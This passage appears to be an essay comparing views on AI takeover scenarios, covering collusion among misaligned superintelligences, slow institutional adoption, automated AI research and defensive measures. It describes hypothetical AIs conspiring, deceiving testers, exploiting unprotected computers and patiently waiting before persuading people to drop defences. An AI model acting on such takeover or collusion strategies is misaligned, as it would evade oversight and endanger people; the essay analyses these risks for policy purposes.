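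Having several rival AIs could also make a conspiracy harder. Finnveden expects misaligned superintelligences to cooperate and divide what they gain. Davidson replied that only one of them would need to side with people and inform on the rest. Humans could offer that AI a deal backed by laws they intend to keep, while AIs breaking the law together would have less reason to trust one another's promises.

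Finnveden liked the idea but doubted it would be reliable. He put the chance that people would make a credible offer below 50 per cent, even if offering AIs a large share of future resources would prevent a takeover. He also thought that once AIs passed some level of ability, people couldn't judge which one was telling the truth. This happens in two of the scenarios, where people fail to act on Claudius's warning about U3 and can't tell from the tests that Elara-3 is right about Agent-4.

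Slow military adoption would give America and China more time to negotiate, but it would also give China more time to attack. Astral Codex Ten considers a period in which everyone can see that America will reach superintelligence three months before China. China might then attack American data centres, though its alarm could also lead to a deal. Slow adoption would lengthen this period, because America would have the AI for some time before it had the weapons the AI could design.

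### Fast laboratories and slow defences

Slow adoption is most dangerous when development stays fast. Sarma and colleagues note that outsiders would then see little of what was happening inside AI companies until someone decided to deploy the results. Voters and officials would judge AI by the modest products they used, so they might be wrong about whether to worry even if they were entirely right about those products.

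Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures in minor jobs to provide warning, but that warning is much less useful if the models that fail are several generations behind the one in the laboratory.

Sarma and colleagues would therefore base safety measures on what AI can do rather than wait until it is widely used. They want companies to measure how much of their own AI research is automated and suggest that governments reconsider their plans if the share passes 50 per cent. Anthropic's figure for the share of research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months. Although that is a different measure, the rise suggests that a slow government might have little time to react as such a threshold approached.

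Outsiders also need measurements of companies' progress instead of staff's opinions. In an experiment that Sarma and colleagues cite, METR found that experienced programmers worked 19 per cent slower with AI tools from early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Newer tools may well speed programmers up, but the experiment still shows that programmers can misjudge the effect.

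Institutions that are slow to adopt AI may be just as slow to adopt defences against it. In one ending of CFG's Plateau scenario, people remove the safeguards from a powerful open model in December 2027. Its developer urges the world to improve computer security, but few take the warning seriously. Hackers then overwhelm small companies and local governments, and better defensive products arrive only in mid-2028. In the other ending, large firms and essential services already have strong defences, and slow change gives most people time to adapt. AI is also less capable in that ending, so the defences don't explain the whole difference. The scenario is about criminals, but U3 would benefit from the same unprotected computers.

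Buterin accepts that people can be slow and lazy and that many government services still use pen and paper. He wants to "armor the sheep", meaning to make everyone harder to hurt, so that safety doesn't depend on a central authority that an AI could capture. He argues that a world as advanced as the one in *AI 2027* would have better defences. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

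Kokotajlo agreed that a friendly rival AI could counter any particular weapon in time, but he argued that none would exist by 2028 because the leading companies would have bought, partnered with or crushed the others. He also disagreed with Buterin that armour is always preferable, since societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers. He conceded that longer timelines leave more room for defence and that an actual attack would probably be messier than the one in the story.

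Slow adoption weakens Buterin's comparison because it would delay the installation of air filters as well as the construction of factories. An attacker needs only a few laboratories to make pathogens, while defenders have to protect millions of buildings. However, a patient AI would wait until it had robots to replace its human workers, and people could install the filters during those years, provided they started before the AI could persuade them not to.
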